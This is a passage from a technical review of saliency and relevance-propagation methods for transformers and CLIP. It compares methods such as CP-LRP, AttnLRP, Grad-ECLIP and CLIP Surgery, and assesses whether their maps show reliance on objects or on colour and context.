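Layer normalisation, which divides activations by their own spread, causes the opposite failure. Doubling all the inputs doesn't change the output, so the gradient in that direction is near zero and almost all the relevance is lost. Ali and colleagues tested gradient × input on a transformer trained on handwritten digits and found that the summed relevance and the model's output came close to moving in opposite directions.

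### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

To fix this, they treat the attention weights as constants when computing the explanation. The head then behaves like a linear layer with weights $A$, and all the relevance goes to the values. They also treat the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. In code, this means detaching both quantities so that no gradient flows through them, then running ordinary gradient × input. Later papers call the method CP-LRP.

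Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP on sentences from film reviews. They started from blank sentences, added words in order of relevance and measured how quickly the model's probability for the right answer rose. The area under that curve was 0.908 for CP-LRP, 0.847 for gradient × input and 0.821 for gradient-weighted attention. Almost all of the gain over gradient × input came from the change to layer normalisation. Treating only the layer-normalisation divisor as a constant gave 0.907, while treating only the attention weights as constants gave 0.855. The test is therefore good evidence for detaching the divisor but weak evidence for treating attention weights as constants.

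The first implementations were also incomplete. They applied LRP rules within attention blocks but had none for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out.

CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance at all, so like gradient-weighted attention it gives no credit to whatever directed the attention. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to include this part of the computation. Their rule gives half of the relevance of each product to the value and half to the attention weight:

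$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, using a first-order approximation of that function:

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_k R_{A_{jk}}\Big)$$

where $Z_{ji}$ is the raw match between query $j$ and key $i$. A last equal split divides this relevance between the query and the key.

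Suppose the class token attends to a dog patch with weight 0.6 and to a grass patch with weight 0.4, and their values are 5 and −2.5. The output is 3 − 1 = 2. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 3 to the dog's value and −1 to the grass's value. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two values, and the same amounts to the two attention weights. If the raw match scores were 0.405 and 0, which the softmax turns into 0.6 and 0.4, the dog's score receives 0.405 × (1.5 − 0.6) = 0.365 and the grass's score receives nothing. The attention weights had 1 unit of relevance in total, so 0.635 is lost.

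Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss. A softmax over $N$ tokens returns $1/N$ for each, even when every raw match is zero, so part of its output does not come from the input. They argue that a hidden bias should absorb that part, as in the linear example, and they regard the relevance absorbed there as preserved. Ali and colleagues want strict conservation, with no bias term.

The main evidence for AttnLRP comes from tests that remove or add parts of the input. Achtibat and colleagues report that it was more faithful than the alternatives on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and that it needed about as much computation as one backward pass. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network. The researchers used this to find a neuron that contributed to the completion "Arctic" for a sentence about ice bears. Switching that neuron off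 and activating a different one changed the completion to "Desert".

### The bracketing problem and the leave-one-out test

When a rule splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, the result depends on how the network groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the bracket, then splits the bracket's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, so the relevance is (6, 6, 12). If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the relevance is (12, 6, 6). The function, its output and its gradients are the same in both cases.

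Their yardstick is the leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when one input is removed:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Setting any of the three factors to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0, so each factor has a leave-one-out score of 24 under either bracketing. These scores sum to 72, so they don't conserve the output. Each score measures how much of the output depends on that input, not the input's share of the total.

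The problem also appears in a trained network. You et al. built two small attention models without a softmax, gave them the same weights and had them classify handwritten digits at 14 by 14 pixels. One model computed $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$, which are mathematically equal. The AttnLRP maps of the two models had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. The same test can't be run on CLIP because standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents regrouping them.

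To examine the softmax rule, You and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer language model, to classify short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They compared each map with leave-one-out scores and recorded the model's output as they removed words in order of relevance.

| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
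|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| SST, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 |

On the short sentences, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. They suggest two reasons. When all raw matches are equal, the attention weights are uniform by default, and the rule may spread relevance over tokens that had no effect. When the matches are large but similar, a first-order approximation can fail to capture how much the output would change if one token were removed. Switching single layers from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's helped most in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6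 and 10. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's split sometimes worked better.

The table also supports AttnLRP in one respect, since removing the words it ranks highest on SST lowers the output to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. Leave-one-out does worse than both, and far worse on IMDB. A long review may praise a film in ten places, and deleting one of them changes little, so leave-one-out gives all ten a low score. Photographs have the same redundancy, since neighbouring squares of a dog carry much the same information. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore only limited evidence that an image's saliency map is accurate. You et al. also note that masking words may produce inputs unlike those BERT was trained on, and that the only attention-based models they tested were BERT and their own small networks.

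### Position, and the cosine at the end of CLIP

All of these rules leave out one of the transformer's inputs, the position vector in each patch token. This vector may make the score depend on where something is as well as what it is. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier LRP methods ignore this position encoding, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to structure and position. It therefore attributes relevance to positions too. For a caption such as "a dog on the left", a map that covers only the content of the patches could miss part of the reason for the match.

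*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) is designed to cover newer vision transformers, which merge patches or restrict attention to windows, without new rules for each design. It sorts the operations in these networks into four types. Linear maps get the ε-rule or the γ-rule. For products of two factors that both depend on the input, such as $AV$, the method holds one factor constant and sends relevance through the other, as CP-LRP does. In normalisations and gates, it holds the divisor or the gate constant. Operations that only rearrange numbers, such as splitting them into heads, pass relevance on unchanged. If each operation conserves relevance, so does any network built from these four types.

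CLIP's score needs the rule for normalisations because the cosine divides by the lengths of the two vectors. Changing the image vector's length doesn't change the cosine, so gradient × input gives shares that sum to zero. For example, an image vector (3, 4) and a text vector (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6, and gradient × input assigns 0.384 to the first coordinate and −0.384 to the second. With the denominator detached, as the rule requires, the shares are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the score.

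The second coordinate stands for image content unrelated to the text. Such content lowers the cosine by turning the image vector away from the text vector, and detaching removes this effect, the −0.384, from the explanation. For example, a photograph of a dog in a crowded room may match "a dog" less well because of everything else in the room, but a map that conserves the score in this way cannot show that.

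Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much relevance is conserved under each treatment of attention. AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 29% and CP-LRP retained 82%. They chose CP-LRP for that reason, although the softmax rule localised objects better on ViT-B. By their standard, a map that has lost 71% of the score no longer decomposes it. Achtibat and colleagues could reply that the missing part belongs to the bias. These figures measure conservation, and a rule can conserve the score without identifying what produced it, as the even split over 196 squares showed.

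Still, checking the sum can catch errors that are hard to see in the map. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP without further rules to five of the newer architectures. On four of them, the relevance at the input summed to zero, yet the point with the highest relevance lay on the object in 80% to 93% of images. Their own method conserves the score exactly only between tokens. At the pixel level, its maps summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the score on the same five architectures, and their appearance depended on the choice of γ.

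For CLIP, they show only examples. In one, a photograph of a koala had a similarity of 0.33 with a matching caption and 0.20 with "a photo of a car", and the koala received more positive relevance with the matching caption. They make no claim about localisation because they found CLIP's evidence diffuse.

### Maps that light up the background

A similarity map is a more direct way to make a map for CLIP, and it doesn't use relevance. The method applies the projection that CLIP uses for the class token to the final vector of each patch token, then computes the cosine between the result and the text vector. In an image of a dog, the background patches often match "dog" better than the patches that show the dog.

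*Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* reported this in 2022. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured it by scaling each map from 0 to 1 and subtracting the average outside the object from the average inside. The difference was negative for all five versions of CLIP they tried, on all four datasets. For ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, it was −19.86 percentage points.

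The patch vectors do distinguish objects from their surroundings, but with the sign reversed, since random noise would have given a difference near zero. The 2022 paper uses this in RCLIP, a reversed version of the map. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the convolutional ResNet-50 version of CLIP had a contrast of −27.88 on VOC, and RCLIP had +27.88. Reversing the map also raised its overlap with the objects from 17.78% to 41.17%.

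Researchers have proposed several causes. The 2022 paper attributes the problem to the step that pools an image's features into one vector. Li and colleagues blame both the attention layers and the features that all texts share. In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues argue that the primary source of noise is the residual connections, which add each token's old content to a layer's output. According to *DeCLIP* (2025), the patch tokens fail to gather information from related regions.

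Li and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a method, CLIP Surgery (the CLIPSurgery of the deletion tests described earlier). Ordinary attention compares queries with keys, which come from different learned maps, and they found that it often links a patch to regions with a different meaning. They compare values with values instead:

$$A_{\mathrm{con}} = \mathrm{softmax}(s \cdot VV^\top)\,V$$

where $s$ is a scale factor. A patch now draws mostly on itself and on patches with similar content. Making this change in the last layer alone moved the contrast on the PASCAL Context dataset from −16.73 to 29.13. Making it in several layers at once disturbed the model and gave −7.73, because each altered layer fed the next. They therefore run a second path beside the original network, starting at layer 7. It collects the outputs of the new attention and skips the feed-forward layers, which they found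 to push the features away from the correct text.

The other part of CLIP Surgery removes scattered hot spots. Li and colleagues noticed that an empty text produces almost the same spots as a real label, so the spots can't be evidence for that label. They average the features over all the candidate labels, giving more weight to labels that score high, and subtract the average. For a single caption, they subtract the features of the empty text. With a list of labels, the map for "dog" therefore depends on the other labels, so it is closer to explaining a choice between labels than to explaining a single score.

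CLIP Surgery needs no training, and Li and colleagues present it as an explanation of the original model. But it builds its map from patch vectors that CLIP never computes, while CLIP's score comes from the original path. Zhao and colleagues object more broadly that similarity maps use only the forward pass, so the features they highlight need not have contributed to the prediction. The final patch vectors certainly don't contribute, because CLIP computes the score from the class token alone. Training never compared those vectors with a text either, so it didn't directly optimize them to match one.

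Maps that follow the class token differ in that they highlight the object more than the background. In the same tests by Li and colleagues on ViT-B/16 and VOC, the contrast was +6.76 for gradient-weighted attention and +8.88 for partial LRP, both far below the 41.64 for CLIP Surgery.

### What the class token takes from each patch

In the last layer, a patch affects the score only through what the class token takes from it. To a first approximation, that contribution is

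$$c_i = \sum_h A^{h}_{0i}\,\Big(v^{h}_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial o^{h}}\Big)$$

where $A^h_{0i}$ is the class token's attention to patch $i$ in head $h$, $v_i^h$ is the patch's value, and $o^h$ is the head's output for the class token. The bracket equals the gradient of the score $S$ with respect to that attention weight. Several methods that look quite different on paper are variants of this product. CP-LRP computes it with the normalisations held constant and passes the result on to earlier layers. One-layer gradient-weighted attention uses the same product but clips negative values in each head.

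Grad-ECLIP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, changes the attention weight. They found that CLIP's softmax attention is extremely sparse, with almost all the weight on a few patches, and concluded that it hides other regions that matter. Their map is

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{\mathrm{cls}}[c]}$$

where $c$ runs over the channels of the value vector and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The loosened weight $\lambda_i$ is the raw match between the class token's query and the patch's key, rescaled so that the lowest match in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Raw matches of 8, 6 and 2 give softmax weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, but loosened weights of 1, 0.67 and 0. The middle patch goes from about a seventh of the top weight to two thirds of it.

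The loosened weights produce fuller maps, and Zhao and colleagues report that these maps also do well in deletion tests. But CLIP gave that patch a weight of 0.12, and the map shows it as if the weight were much higher. A warm region in a Grad-ECLIP map may hold content that would have supported the match if the class token had taken more of it. For images, the method uses only the last layer, so it has the same blind spot as the one-layer relevance map. For captions, it sums over the last eight layers.

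*LeGrad* drops the attention weight and keeps only the gradient. At each layer, it averages the tokens and compares the average with the text to get a provisional score. It then takes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention weights, sets negative values to zero, and averages over heads and query tokens. The final map is the mean over all layers. Because LeGrad adds layers instead of multiplying them, it avoids the older rule's scaling problem.

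With the toy gradients from the previous section, this procedure gives the dog (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35 and the grass (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05. The attention weights no longer matter directly. A gradient without its weight estimates how much the score would rise if the model attended to a patch slightly more, so a patch can receive a high value even if the model barely attended to it. The provisional scores are also not part of CLIP's own output.

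Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, keep the attention weight as it is and ask what kind of content it carries. They compute the vector that each patch adds to the class token in a given layer,

$$C_i = \sum_h W_{\mathrm{proj}}\big(A^h_{0i}\,W^h_{OV}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the patch token, LN is layer normalisation, $W_{OV}^h$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $W_{\mathrm{proj}}$ is CLIP's final projection. The result can be matched with any text. On COCO photographs, Liu and colleagues checked whether the patch that best matched an object's name lay inside the object's box. They also averaged the vectors inside each box and checked whether the best-matching category was the right one. The table gives their results for the last layer of ViT-B/16.

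| Vector matched with the text | Best patch inside the box | Box given the right category |
|---|---|---|
| Patch token entering the layer | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| Output of attention for the patch | 48.9% | 35.7% |
| The same after adding the old token | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| Final patch vector | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Patch's contribution to the class token | 65.7% | 43.1% |

The contributions point to the object more than three times as often as the final patch vectors do. The larger ViT-L/14 shows the same pattern, with 68.9% for the contributions and 14.0% for the final patch vectors. The loss occurs where the residual connection adds the old token back, which supports Lan and colleagues' diagnosis. The last feed-forward layer seems to do little further harm. When Liu and colleagues replaced its output at every patch with the average over all patches, the pointing score was 18.1%, close to the original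 19.9%.

They also tested the last layer's values without attention weights. With these values alone, the box was located in only 21.8% of cases, and on average the values matched the object's name equally well inside and outside the box. So background patches hold content that resembles the text, but the class token takes in little of it. A map that ignores the class token's attention will show that content anyway.

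The background highlights in similarity maps therefore come mostly from the readout. Every row of the table used the same model and weights, and the highlights moved onto the object once the map followed how patches contribute to the score. A similarity map for "dog" that highlights the lawn reflects vectors that CLIP discards, and doesn't show that CLIP used the grass to match the photograph.

A background highlight in a map of contributions is more serious. For about a third of the objects, the patch whose contribution best matched the name lay outside the box, so the class token did take in something from the background that resembled the text. This may have been scenery that usually accompanies the object, or information about the object itself that earlier layers had moved into a background patch. Contributions in the last layer can't separate these cases, for the same reason that a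 one-layer relevance map can't. Relevance rules that run back to the input could in principle separate them, if researchers agreed on how to carry relevance through attention.

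## The view that the maps show reliance on entities and meaning

The first evidence for this view is that the map for a single photograph can change when the text changes. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the heat moved from a person's hands to the legs when the word changed from "holding" to "standing", although CLIP's training had no labels for either. People who hold this view conclude that the image encoder has learned to represent such things, and that the text determines which one the map highlights. In *PIGEON*, a paper about working out where a photograph was taken, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) credit CLIP's training with giving it "a deeper semantic understanding of scenes".

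The pattern also holds in a pointing game that Zhao and colleagues ran on 12,419 ImageNet photographs from 919 categories. The hottest point of their own map, Grad-ECLIP, lay on the named object in 89% of the photographs. The figure was 47% for gradient-weighted attention and 12% for raw attention, which does not depend on the text. A few colour rules seem unlikely to find 919 kinds of object. But most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map only has to separate it from the background, and the comparison does not include a baseline that always guesses the centre of the image.

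A map can also change with the text even when the model doesn't recognise the objects named. For example, a model might have learned only the usual colour of the object each noun names. Given a photograph of a banana and a tomato, its map would highlight the yellow fruit for "banana" and the red one for "tomato". Testing the model on a green banana, or a banana next to a lemon, would reveal this reliance on colour. Without such a test, highlighting on the named fruit could be due to the kind of fruit, its colour or both.

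### A version of CLIP that learned to count

Number seems to be a better test of meaning than a single object, because a patch showing one object doesn't show how many there are in the image. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), Paiss and colleagues try to teach CLIP to count, then use relevance maps to check what it learned. They suggest two reasons why ordinary CLIP counts badly. Captions rarely give an exact number above six, since people write "a group of" or "many" instead. The number also seldom helps the model find the right caption, because the nouns are usually enough.

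They built a training set in which the number was correct and mattered. They kept web captions that contained a spelled-out number from "two" to "ten", ran an object detector on each image, and kept the pair only if the most common object appeared that many times. This left about 37,000 examples for each number from two to six, falling to about 1,500 for ten. For every example they wrote a false caption by changing only the number, so "five dogs" might become "eight dogs". They then added a second loss to CLIP's usual one. For a single image it is

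$$L_{\mathrm{count}} = -\log\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{s'}} = \log\left(1+e^{\,s'-s}\right)$$

where $s$ is the image's similarity to the true caption and $s'$ its similarity to the false one. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Recognising the dogs raises both equally, so the loss falls only if the model picks up the number of dogs, or something that goes along with the number.

Their benchmark, CountBench, has 540 images, 60 for each number from two to ten. The model compares each image with nine versions of its caption that differ only in the number, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/32.

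| Training | Correct number | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 31.67% | 1.53 |
| Further training on general web data | 32.94% | 1.44 |
| Checked counting examples, no counting loss | 44.26% | 0.97 |
| Counting loss, captions not checked | 49.81% | 1.28 |
| Counting loss and checked examples | 75.93% | 0.49 |

BASIC-S, a different image-text model, improved from 17.97% to 69.02%. The retrained CLIP kept its general ability, scoring 64.06% on ImageNet, compared with 62.93% before retraining.

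To see what the model had learned, Paiss and colleagues made maps with the method of Chefer and colleagues. In the captions, the number word had a much larger share of the relevance than in the original CLIP. In the images, the maps highlighted all the counted objects, whereas the original model's maps mostly highlighted one of them. The word scores are again only shares of a total, so they don't show how much "four" added to the match.

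A model that responded to every object in an image would produce similar maps. Paiss and colleagues therefore took an image with five stars and made maps for the texts "two" to "six". The retrained model's maps highlighted the stars only for "five", while the original model's maps highlighted every kind of object in the image. They conclude that the retrained model "does not exploit shortcuts or undesired content".

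That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence from the control. The test with wrong numbers does show that, for this image, the heat on the five stars depends on the word "five" and isn't a fixed response to the picture. But it uses only one image, and five stars together commonly represent a top rating, so a model could have learned them as a unit without counting.

The control also does not exclude shortcuts that involve the objects themselves. Paiss and colleagues note that web images with high counts tend to be simple flat collections of items rather than real scenes. This bias affects both their training set and CountBench, which they filtered in the same way. A model could therefore learn to associate "ten" with a tidy grid of small things, and its maps would cover every item because the items make up the grid. One of the paper's failure cases is an image whose objects form a grid typical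 of a different count, and we would expect such a model to fail there.

Maps are better at exposing shortcuts that lie away from the counted objects. When searching for "nine hearts", the original CLIP retrieved a picture with eleven hearts and a printed "9". If the match came from the numeral, a good map would show heat there. Finding out whether a model used the count or the layout requires changing the image, for example by painting out one star and checking whether the best caption drops from "five" to "four".

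The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the maps, since they cover 540 images and the candidate captions differ only in the number. Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, tried to reproduce them but lacked the original training data, which Google had not released. They collected about 2,000 counting images, a hundredth of the original number, and trained with batches of 5 instead of 32,768. Their best version, which used a modified loss, reached 28.88%, barely above their baseline of 27.5%. They did not beat the baseline with the original loss. Because they had so little data, their results are weak evidence against the method, but the main result still lacks independent confirmation.

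Even if the retrained model does count, its maps are weak evidence that ordinary CLIP does. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) tested a range of CLIP models on hand-built image and text sets and concluded that they do not understand quantity well. *CountVideoBench* (2026) still lists counting as a documented weakness of models that use this type of image encoder.

### Matching phrases to regions

The most direct attempt to test this view with maps for ordinary CLIP is a University of Amsterdam student project, *Quantifying CLIP's ability to Perform Cross-Modal Grounding Using Attention-Model Explainability* (Bagad, de Goede and Hilders, 2022). The students tested whether CLIP uses the relevant parts of an image when it matches the image to a caption. They compared relevance maps, made by the method of Chefer and colleagues, with outlines from Panoptic Narrative Grounding, a dataset that links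 phrases in long descriptions to outlines of the regions they describe.

Bagad and colleagues used two baselines. One replaced the map with random attributions to show how much overlap to expect by chance. The other gave CLIP only one of its two inputs. The second is more useful because many photographs contain a few large, obvious things that a map could highlight without any caption. If the overlap is higher with both inputs, the increase must come from combining image and text. The researchers concluded that CLIP can do this kind of matching "to an extent" and that it focuses on the relevant signals.

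They also state that they assume the attribution method perfectly represents CLIP's behaviour, and the conclusion depends on that assumption. Without it, a high overlap could mean either that CLIP used the right regions or that the method is good at outlining objects, and a low overlap would be just as ambiguous.

The captions cause a further difficulty. One describes two zebras "in black white color". As with the yellow banana, heat would fit the zebras' outline whether CLIP had recognised the animals or only responded to their stripes, and neither baseline can distinguish between these explanations.

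### Concrete words get more relevance

Maps over the words of a caption avoid the problem of overlapping regions, since "zebra" and "striped" are separate words. Zhao and colleagues used these maps to study which kinds of words CLIP relies on. They took the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions and calculated each word's relevance in every caption where it appeared, scaled so that the most relevant word in each caption scored 1. They compared each word's average relevance with its rating in a public database, in which people had rated English words from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete).

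Concrete words received more relevance than abstract ones. Concreteness accounts for about a third of the variation in relevance between words ($r^2 = 0.32$), which is a sizeable effect for a single property. Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP has learned concrete visual concepts better than abstract ones and relies on them more.

Concrete words might have higher relevance simply because they were more common in training. Zhao and colleagues found no obvious relation between a word's frequency and its relevance, but they counted words in OpenWebText because CLIP's training captions are not public. OpenWebText imitates the web pages used to train the language model GPT-2, and words like "frisbee" are probably much more common in photo captions than on ordinary web pages. Their count therefore doesn't settle whether frequency explains the result.

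A more basic problem is that a concrete word need not name an entity. Zhao and colleagues give "red" and "blue" as examples of concrete visual concepts. Many concrete nouns also have a typical colour. A model that matched "banana" to yellow, for example, would give the word high relevance. The colour-only matcher imagined earlier would probably show the same trend, because it would have nothing to match with words like "the" or "idea". The correlation is good evidence that CLIP relies on words for visible things, but it doesn't show which visible property of those things CLIP uses.

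### Whether the maps help people predict CLIP

If the maps reveal how CLIP scores captions, people who see them should be better at predicting its scores. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 34 participants and ten images, each paired with two captions. Participants predicted which caption CLIP would score higher, first for five images without maps and then for the other five with Grad-ECLIP maps for both captions. Across participants, each image appeared equally often in the two conditions. Accuracy was 67.6% without maps and 80.0% with them.

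This is a better kind of evidence than a few attractive heat maps, because the participants could be wrong, but both the study and the effect were small. Participants gave 136 correct answers out of 170 with maps, compared with 115 without. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because everyone did the set without maps first. This order was meant to keep the maps from influencing their first impression of the model, but by the second set they had already judged five images and seen more examples of CLIP's scores. A group that did both sets without maps would have shown how much practice helped.

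Participants could also predict better without knowing what kind of cue CLIP used. Suppose one caption's map falls on an object and the other's scatters over the background. A participant could pick the first caption just because its map is tidier, and this would work whether CLIP had recognised the object or had only matched its colour. The study supports the claim that the maps carry some information about the score, but it doesn't show whether that information is about entities.

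### Category names outweigh descriptions

Some of the best support for this view comes from experiments without maps. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared how well CLIP classifies images from category names, such as "a photo of a bird", and from descriptions of details, such as "a red beak and striped wings". Averaged over three datasets and three model architectures, CLIP was right 78.24% of the time with names alone and 24.31% with descriptions alone. When it had to pick both the right name and a matching detail, it succeeded only 2.28% of the time.

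The similarity scores show the same preference. Matching captions scored about 19 to 27. Replacing the correct name with a wrong one lowered the score by 5.91 points on average, while replacing a fitting detail with an absurd one, as in "a bird with blue wheels", lowered it by only 0.23. On a dataset of flowers, captions with the wrong details scored slightly higher than those with the right ones.

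If CLIP relied mainly on colours and textures, we would expect a list of them to do much better than 24%. The word "bird" evidently adds something that "a red beak and striped wings" does not. People who think CLIP responds to entities would expect this result, and it agrees with the high relevance of concrete nouns in the caption maps.

Part of the gap has more ordinary causes. A language model wrote the descriptions for whole categories, so a detail such as a red beak may not be visible in a particular photograph, and several categories may share it. Even a perfect observer would often fail to tell two birds apart by it. CLIP also learned from web captions, which probably name a thing much more often than they list its parts.

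The experiment also changed only the text. It shows that the name matters more than the details in the caption, but not what the name matches in the image. "Flamingo" could get its high score from a large area of pink. Xue and colleagues describe the result as a preference for global over local patterns, and a global pattern can be a recognised animal or an overall arrangement of colours. They found that CLIP responded better to details when they gave it random crops of the image, so the information was at least partly available to it.

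A model can also respond to names without responding to meaning. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that CLIP ignores negation. CLIP's accuracy on captions that deny an object is about 100% minus its accuracy on captions that name the object, so it gets "no dog" right on just those examples where it gets "dog" wrong. This result fits the view's claim about entities much better than its claim about meaning.

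### Road signs and vegetation in geolocation

The geolocation model PIGEON is an example of people using saliency maps to make a successful model seem understandable. To build it, Haas and colleagues trained CLIP further on street-level photographs with captions about location, climate and traffic, then added a layer that assigns an image to one of 2,203 regions of the world. On 5,000 test locations, it named the right country 92% of the time. It also won all six matches against a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street view comes from.

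Good human players look for clues such as road markings and utility poles. Haas and colleagues report that the model attends to the same clues, including vegetation and signs, without being trained to. They say this makes its strong performance explainable and could help professionals discover new strategies.

The PIGEON paper shows maps for two locations, one in Canada and one in New Zealand, out of a validation set of thousands. It doesn't explain how the researchers chose these two or describe the other maps. Each map uses a caption naming the correct country, such as "This photo is located in Canada". The maps therefore explain how well the image matches a caption that the researchers already knew to be true. PIGEON's guesses come from the added layer and a later step that compares image vectors, so the maps don't explain the guesses that won the games.

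The objects in these maps also make it hard to tell whether the model is recognising objects or responding to colour. Vegetation is recognisable as an object, but it also has a distinctive texture and a green colour. With road markings, the colour of the line may itself be the clue. Haas and colleagues knew that the model might learn shortcuts in training, so they put the month into some captions to keep it from simply linking snow with polar regions. But they didn't test whether the model used the road markings in their two maps as objects or as streaks of colour.

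Their other results suggest that recognisable objects may not be the only cues. They trained a sister model on photographs from Flickr and Wikipedia, and it located a picture of a person drinking from a red cup to within 13 kilometres. It is hard to name an object in such a scene that would narrow the location that much.

Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*. They used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, instead of CLIP, and trained it to tell France, India and Japan apart. For 600 images, they took the highest-scoring regions of the network's saliency maps and used a segmentation model to cut out object-like pieces. They then measured the network's accuracy with these pieces covered and with only these pieces visible.

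The pieces from the maps consistently mattered more than random crops of similar size. This is much stronger evidence that the maps mark useful regions than two selected pictures provide. The pieces included vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, as well as some with no clear shape. But the segmentation step makes the pieces look like objects whatever cues the network used, and a crop of a street sign includes its colours and lettering style as well as its identity. The random crops could also land on empty sky or bare road, so a harder test would have been to compare the pieces with equally object-like ones from low-relevance parts of the map.

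## The view that the maps show reliance on colour, single words and context

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose paper also provides evidence for the opposite view. They used their maps to find out which properties of an object CLIP responds to, and found that colour mattered more than shape and position hardly mattered. Each word in a phrase seemed to act independently. Some maps also show heat on an object's surroundings, such as the water around the water ouzel. Together, these results suggest that CLIP adds up loosely connected cues and doesn't need to work out what a picture shows.

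### Yellow bananas and oddly coloured fruit

Zhao and colleagues made maps for the text "banana" on three pictures. In a photograph, they found that the yellow of the fruit dominated the match. In a pencil sketch, which had no colour, the heat followed the curve of the fruit. In a coloured drawing with yellow areas and black curved lines, the heat fell mainly on the yellow. They infer that CLIP relies more on colour than on shape when a picture has both.

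The coloured drawing is the most useful of the three because its lines and its yellow areas are in different places. But the yellow area is also the body of the fruit, so the map for a model that recognised a banana could show heat there too.

Changing the colour of the fruit is a better test. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) started from a public set of photographs of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables. They paired each kind with nine colours, searched the web for phrases such as "purple lemon", and removed irrelevant results by hand. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP named 81.02% of the ordinary pictures correctly but only 51.25% of the 6,050 oddly coloured ones. It tended to confuse a yellow aubergine with other yellow things, such as a lemon.

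Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point fall to colour. Colour probably doesn't explain all of it, because the new set also contains sketches and drawings, which CLIP may classify less accurately whatever their colour. Still, reliance on colour would produce errors like the confusion with lemons, and no map could have established that confusion.

The same result also limits the claim that CLIP relies on colour, because CLIP still identified many fruits whose usual colour was missing. Guessing among the 37 kinds would be right only 2.7% of the time. People also recognise a banana partly by its yellow colour. Colour is a legitimate cue, and relying on it becomes a fault when it outweighs all the others, as with the aubergine.

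Another experiment by Gare and colleagues helps explain the earlier finding that category names work much better than descriptions. Descriptions that a language model wrote from the category name alone reached 15.5% accuracy on ImageNet. When the researchers chose and weighted attribute words using 16 labelled images per category, accuracy rose to 45.5%. Poor descriptions therefore explain part of the gap, which weakens the case for entities. But the higher accuracy doesn't prove that CLIP classifies by attributes. In a related test, a classifier that used only similarities to random strings reached 65.4%, compared with 71.1% for real attribute words. Random strings can work this well because a long enough list of similarities preserves most of the image vector, whatever the words mean.

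### Colour, shape and position in simple scenes

CLEVR is a set of computer-drawn scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders, with annotations that list the properties of every object. In 50 of these scenes, Zhao and colleagues outlined the objects that fitted a given word, such as "red" or "small". They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the map for that word agreed with the outlines. The average was highest for colour (0.67), followed by shape (0.60), material (0.58), size (0.46) and position (0.28).

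A separate comparison used maps for "sphere", "left sphere" and "left". Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map matched the left-hand sphere. The map for "small cube" also differed little from the one for "cube", and "left red thing" gave nearly the same map as "red".

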